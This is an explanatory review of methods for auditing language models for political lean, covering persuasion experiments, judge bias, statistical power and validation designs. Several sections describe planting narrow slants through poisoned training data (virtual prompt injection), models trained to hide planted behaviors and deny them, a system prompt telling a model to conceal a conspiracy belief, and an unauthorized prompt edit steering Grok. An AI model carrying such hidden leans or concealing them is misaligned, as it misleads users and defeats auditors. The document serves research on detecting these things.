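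Readers may not notice when an answer influences them, so some researchers measure the influence itself. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain to rate their view of feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes before answering again. The researchers either told the model to maintain one of the two positions if it was tenable or assigned it no position. They never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

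Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points toward "not far enough" when GPT-4o argued that side, 0.38 points toward "too far" when it argued the other, and 0.37 points toward "not far enough" when it had no assigned side. The arithmetic for reverse-keyed questions fits these results well. If shifts toward "not far enough" are negative, half the difference between the two assigned-side results is 0.67, the effect of the assigned position in either direction. Half their sum is −0.29, a shift toward "not far enough" whichever side the model argued, which is close to the −0.37 with no side assigned.

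GPT-4o also argued differently for the two positions. It introduced evidence in 98% of the "not far enough" conversations and 88% of the "too far" ones. When it argued "too far", it hedged and changed the subject more often. It also addressed the reasons of only 25% of the users who disagreed with it, compared with 83% when it argued "not far enough".

A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced these percentages, so they depend on how it classifies evidence and evasion. The researchers compared its coding of 19 conversations with their own and found about 92% agreement. The opinion shifts don't depend on a judge, which makes them the more reliable part of the study.

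Participants didn't rate either assigned position as more persuasive, even though one had moved opinions much further. This suggests that an asymmetry can affect people's views without affecting their impression of the conversation, so ratings of perceived slant may miss it.

The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o leaned toward feminism or had better arguments available for that side. Frantzi and colleagues acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer. They tested one topic and one model, which is now retired.

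Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, studied whether models argue better for positions they already favor. They asked four models for their position on moral dilemmas and other subjective questions, and kept 145 questions on which every model's position stayed the same when the question was reworded. The models then debated each other on both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four did better when they argued for the position they had chosen.

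A second judge, GPT-5, gave the opposite result. It compared arguments that the same model had written both for and against its original position, without being told which were which. GPT-5 generally rated the arguments against that position as clearer and more relevant, and found that they cited more evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own position may take more effort and produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. The debate judge's own views offer a simpler explanation for the first result. In debates where both sides argued at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same position in about 85% of its judgments on a given question, whichever models were debating. Suppose a judge always votes for its own position and shares a debater's position on 70% of questions. The debater will win 70% of its debates when it argues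 for its own position and 30% when it argues against it, even if its arguments are equally good in both cases.

An auditor could separate the two explanations by comparing debaters that originally held a position with debaters that didn't, when both argue for it on the same question. The judge's preference for the position would help both groups equally, so any advantage for the first group would have to come from their arguments.

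## Checking an audit against models with a known lean

Control essays with a known slant can test the judge, but an auditor who wants to test the topics, templates, scoring and statistics together has to run the whole audit on a model whose lean they already know. Nobody knows the true topic-specific lean (δ_mt) of an ordinary chat model, so the auditor can't tell whether a flag on healthcare is a hit or a false alarm. If a researcher has made a model lean on healthcare without changing its stance on immigration, the auditor can count flags on healthcare as hits and flags on immigration as false alarms.

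### Leans planted on one topic

Researchers have been able to plant narrow leans since at least 2023. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, made a small chat model, Alpaca 7B, negative about a single subject. They replaced 1% of its 52,000 training examples with questions about Joe Biden, paired with answers that another model had written under an instruction to be subtly negative. The instruction itself wasn't in the training data. The trained model's answers to general questions were about as good as before, and its answers about other people hardly changed:

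| Subject | Negative answers, original model | Negative answers, trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.0% | 44.5% |
| Kamala Harris | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| Elon Musk | 1.0% | 0.5% |

An item bias test that treated the original and trained models as the two groups would easily find this lean. The median change across Biden and the nine comparison subjects was about 0.3 points. With that median subtracted, the change for Biden is about 44 points from zero, and the change for every other subject is within two points of zero.

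An audit of the trained model alone could miss a planted lean. The original model was negative about Trump more often than about Biden, by 35.5 points. The trained model was negative about Biden more often, by 8.5 points, so an auditor who compared only these two politicians might conclude that the trained model was more even-handed. Part of the original gap may come from the questions, which ChatGPT wrote separately for each person. Still, a researcher who plants a lean knows only how the model changed from the original, which may have had a lean of its own.

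The same amount of training raised the share of negative answers from 10% to 32% for abortion and from 6% to 72% for OpenAI. Yan and colleagues suggest that a model's attitude is harder to change on subjects that its original training text covered at length. A researcher who wants leans of equal size therefore can't just use equal amounts of training data, and has to measure each lean after planting it.

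### When the auditor doesn't know the topic

An audit with a fixed list of topics can only find leans on those topics. Some researchers instead have a second language model question the audited model freely and guess what is wrong with it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) provides 56 models for testing such methods. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors and was further trained not to admit it. Two of the behaviors are political: skepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. On one version of the model with the AI regulation lean, an investigator model, Claude Haiku 4.5, identified the lean in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat access, but in 15 of 16 with a tool that automatically generated many varied prompts.

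Matched requests about "AI regulation" in general might miss this lean too, because it appears only when the model discusses a particular law. An auditor could test this, since the models are public. The 14 behaviors come in four versions each, so eight of the models have a political lean and the other 48 could serve as controls. These controls would be rough, because a model trained to flatter its users may also answer political requests differently.

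The success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior. Averaged over tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. An auditor who plants every lean the same way could therefore greatly overestimate how well a method works. The experiment also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the investigator made ten guesses per run and Sheshadri and colleagues counted a success if any of them was right, even if the other nine were wrong.

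Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted two harmless preferences in language models, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta. They measured how often each model expressed its preference when asked about the subject and when asked about unrelated subjects, then chose versions that expressed it clearly in the first case and almost never in the second. An auditing program that didn't know the subject found the preference in 37% of sessions for owls and 33% for Fanta.

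Their own method raised these figures to 70% and 100%. It trains a small add-on that makes a clean copy of the original model imitate the suspect model. The add-on is too small to copy every difference between the two models, so it mostly learns the most consistent one, which then shows up in the copy's ordinary answers. But the method needs the original model and the suspect model's output probabilities, and outside auditors of closed chat models usually have neither.

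### Detecting a change in the instructions

The closest existing trial for political audits is *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025), which asked a model a few open-ended questions, changed its system prompt to give it a lean, and asked again. In one experiment the new prompt gave the model a religious outlook. In another it gave the model a belief in a political conspiracy theory and told it not to mention this. The questions in that experiment were about politics in general, so the lean could show only indirectly.

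The test converts the answers into embeddings and compares the average embedding before and after the possible prompt change. It then shuffles the answers between the two batches many times to see how often chance produces an equally large difference. Across experiments on four models, it detected 444 of 454 changed prompts and raised five false alarms in 196 comparisons where the prompt was the same. These results include 50 comparisons using Grok 4's real system prompt and a version with a conservative Christian slant, all of which the test got right.

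In these results, the test detects very well that something changed, but it responds to any change in the answers. Kröger and Barkett warn that even a typo in the system prompt can trigger it. Their controls used identical prompts, so the low false alarm rate doesn't measure how the test would respond to a harmless edit. Better controls would include new instructions about formatting or tone. The test also doesn't identify which topic moved or in which direction, which an item bias test could do.

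Repeated monitoring adds to the false alarms. At a 5% threshold, an auditor who checks one topic every week would expect 2.6 false alarms a year, and one who checks 150 topics every week would expect 390.

### Grok and the question of intent

A widely reported case in a deployed chatbot also involved a system prompt. On May 14, 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions. In an example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), someone asked for a baseball player's statistics, and Grok gave them before discussing attacks on white farmers.

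xAI said that an unauthorized change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's review process and violated its policies, and xAI reversed it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident that February, as The Decoder (2025) points out. After the May incident, it published Grok's system prompts.

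If xAI's account is right, whoever changed the prompt was deliberately trying to steer Grok. The company's statement is good evidence of that, because a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing instruction. It is much weaker evidence of what xAI's management wanted, since the company was also defending itself. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators had instructed it to address the topic, but a chatbot can make up an explanation for its own behavior, so this would mean little without xAI's statement.

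The case was easy to notice because the model brought up the topic in conversations about baseball. If the new prompt had affected only answers about South Africa, an auditor would have found the effect only if the list of topics included a South African one. Researchers also can't easily test their methods on the real instruction, because xAI hadn't published it when Kröger and Barkett wrote their paper.

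An audit would reveal even less about intent if the lean came from training. Yan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an outsider slips slanted examples into a public dataset and an unsuspecting developer trains on it. The model's answers would look the same if the developer had added the examples on purpose, or if an ordinary dataset happened to contain them. Reading the training data may not show intent either. Talaei and colleagues planted preferences using text on unrelated subjects, so a reviewer would have found nothing about owls or Fanta in it. To establish intent, an investigator would need evidence such as prompt histories, training instructions or internal messages.

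### Models trained to be more even-handed

An audit should also detect the change when a developer reduces a model's stance asymmetries. Political Consistency Training, which Phan and colleagues introduced alongside their Polarized Contrastive Pairs benchmark, provides one test. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B, an open model, on about 1,000 prompts, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge.

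Half of the prompts had the form "Tell me about [a controversial topic]." For each topic, Gemini wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. It then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 to 5, with those two answers as the ends, and the reward was highest at the midpoint. To discourage evasive answers, the researchers multiplied this reward by a separate reward for helpfulness. A balanced, fully helpful answer earned 12 points, a balanced but evasive one earned 4, and a fully helpful one at either end of the scale earned 3. The other half of the prompts were questions about how good or bad something was, and Qwen earned more for answering them directly.

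| Measure | Original Qwen3-14B | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |
| Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs | 82% | 98% |

A model can learn to exploit the quirks of the judge used in training, which here was Gemini, so Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to produce the two consistency scores. They also rescored the answers with three other judges. Sentiment Consistency rose by 41 points with GPT-5.5, 39 with Gemini, 37 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gain was no larger with Gemini than with GPT-5.5, so exploiting Gemini's quirks can't explain most of it.

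The improvement on Anthropic's pairs is more informative, because those prompts are very different from the training prompts. Two audits with different designs both detected an effect of the training, which suggests that they measure something in common. However, the trained model was compared only with the original model, so some of the gain could come from any training that makes a model more forthcoming. Refusals on Anthropic's pairs also fell, from 4% to zero, which is consistent with this explanation.

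The trained model still preferred left-wing policies when it had to choose between two proposals. Its score moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale that puts Kamala Harris at −9.6 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. A model can therefore argue both sides almost equally well and still have a clear lean on a questionnaire.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) included a better control. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on answers written from four editorial perspectives: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. Each training prompt had a label describing the perspective of the evaluator who would supposedly judge the answer. At test time, they used a label the model had never seen, "unbiased", on the idea that a model that has learned what the labels mean can extend the pattern to a new one.

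Harris and colleagues also trained one version without labels and another with the labels shuffled so that they no longer matched the answers. On Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, the model trained with correct labels was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels and 49.4% with shuffled ones. The shuffled version was trained on as much extra text, so the gain must come from the match between labels and answers. Harris and colleagues caution that Claude models both wrote the training answers and judged the results, which may have favored their method.

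The original model, which was not trained on slanted answers, scored 82.0%, so Evaluation-Conditioned Training undid only about half of the damage from the slanted data.

The other two versions may have scored near 50% without favoring either side. They were trained on answers that were strong when the perspective matched the side requested and weak when it didn't. Without usable labels, they may have given strong and weak answers more or less at random, in which case the two answers in a pair would match about half the time.

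Labels like these could help test an audit, because they let an experimenter change a model's slant without retraining it. But they change its slant on every topic, as do the left-wing and right-wing fine-tunes of Wachter and colleagues. Checking an item bias test requires models that are slanted on some topics and not others.

### A validation for item bias tests

Suppose an experimenter takes a chat model and a list of 150 topics, and randomly divides the topics into three groups:

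| Topics | What the experimenter changes | What a flag means |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | The model's answers for one side | A hit |
| 30 | A phrase in a few of the audit's templates | A false alarm caused by wording |
| 90 | Nothing | A false alarm |

The auditor doesn't know which topics are in which group. The auditor also audits the original model, because that model's existing leans would otherwise look like false alarms.

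The simplest way to create a lean of known size is to replace some of the model's answers before they are judged. If the model meets the audit's standard on 90% of requests for each side, replacing a random ninth of one side's answers with refusals lowers that side to 80%, a gap of 0.8 in log odds. Refusals are easy for a judge to recognize, so the experimenter should repeat the test with slightly weaker essays in place of the refusals, and then with a fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model's lean would be more realistic, but its size would be known less exactly.

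To test whether the audit catches wording artifacts, the experimenter could put "Obamacare" into two of the ten healthcare templates. A good audit would trace the resulting gap to those templates instead of reporting a lean.

Before blaming the audit for a miss, the experimenter has to confirm that the lean is there. Phan and colleagues asked four leading models to write pairs of answers, one with a hidden slant to each side. A judge found a strong difference between the two answers in at least 94% of pairs from Gemini, Claude and Grok, but in only 12% of pairs from GPT-5.5. More than half of GPT-5.5's pairs were nearly or completely indistinguishable, so an audit that found no lean in them might have been right. The judge also knew which slant each answer was supposed to have, and a blind reader might have found even less difference.

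Suppose the audit flags 24 of the 30 topics with leans, 9 of the 30 with wording artifacts and 5 of the 90 unchanged topics. The hit rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 90%, and the false alarm rates are 30% for topics with wording artifacts and 6% for unchanged topics. Of the 38 flags, 24 (about 63%) are correct, but that share would be much lower in a real audit if few topics had leans.

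The experimenter should also plant an equal lean on all 150 topics, which the test is expected to miss. In a separate run, the experimenter should plant the same lean on only 90 topics, which may lead the test to flag the other 60. Running both cases would show auditors what these failures look like.

No published study appears to have validated DIF tests in this way for political stance. Psychometricians routinely run this kind of check with simulated answers. *Reliability-Targeted Simulation of Item Response Data* (2025), for example, plants DIF in 20% of the items on a simulated test. It separately counts detections of those items, false alarms on the other items, and false alarms on tests with no DIF. Separating the two kinds of false alarm is useful because a biased item can contaminate the matching score and cause false alarms on unbiased items.

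The nearest example for language models is a simulation in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026). It matches the size of a real safety test (61 model configurations, 315 prompts and ten languages) and plants DIF in 10% to 50% of the prompts. The method under test then chooses 40 anchors. When the planted shifts were balanced in direction, at most 4.2% of the chosen anchors had DIF, even with DIF in half the prompts. This is encouraging, but political leans may mostly favor one side, and one-sided shifts make anchors without DIF harder to find. The simulation also generates answers from an item response model, so it can't reveal problems with a judge or with the wording of a request.

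### How many prompts an audit needs

An auditor who tests 150 topics at the 5% level should expect 7.5 false flags on average if the model has no leans. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is over 99.9%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/150, or about 0.00033. The chance of any false flag is then at most 5%.

A stricter threshold makes real leans harder to detect. Suppose a model meets the standard on 90% of requests for one side of a topic and 80% for the other. The number of independent prompts needed per side is approximately:

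n = [z_α√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.9 and 0.8, and p̄ is their average, 0.85. The threshold determines z_α, which is 1.96 at the 5% level. The power, or the chance of detecting a lean that exists, determines z_β, which is 0.84 for 80% power. The formula gives about 199 prompts per side. The Bonferroni correction raises z_α to 3.59 and the number of prompts per side to about 500.

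The 500 answers per side must come from different prompt templates. Suppose the auditor instead collects ten answers from each template, and answers from the same template have a correlation of 0.2. The correction for clustering then multiplies the number of answers needed by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, to about 1,400 per side from 140 templates. For 150 topics with two sides each, that is 420,000 answers. Using 500 templates once each would require only 150,000. The auditor could use the same templates for every topic, and IssueBench already has more than enough.

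The calculation is somewhat pessimistic for matched requests, because any template effect that both sides share cancels out of the gap.

Large leans take far fewer prompts to detect. If the rates are 90% and 60%, about 80 independent prompts per side are enough, even after the Bonferroni correction. Anthropic's audit averaged only nine pairs per topic. With that many, an auditor would have less than a 10% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 80% on a given topic, even without any correction.

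An auditor who only wants a list of topics to investigate can use a less strict method. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, introduced in 1995, limits the expected share of false flags among all flags, instead of the chance of even one. At a limit of 10%, a list of 20 flagged topics would contain about two false ones on average. The auditor could then retest those 20 topics with new templates, dividing the threshold by 20 instead of 150. Neither correction protects against wording artifacts or unequal requests, because the gaps they produce are not due to chance.
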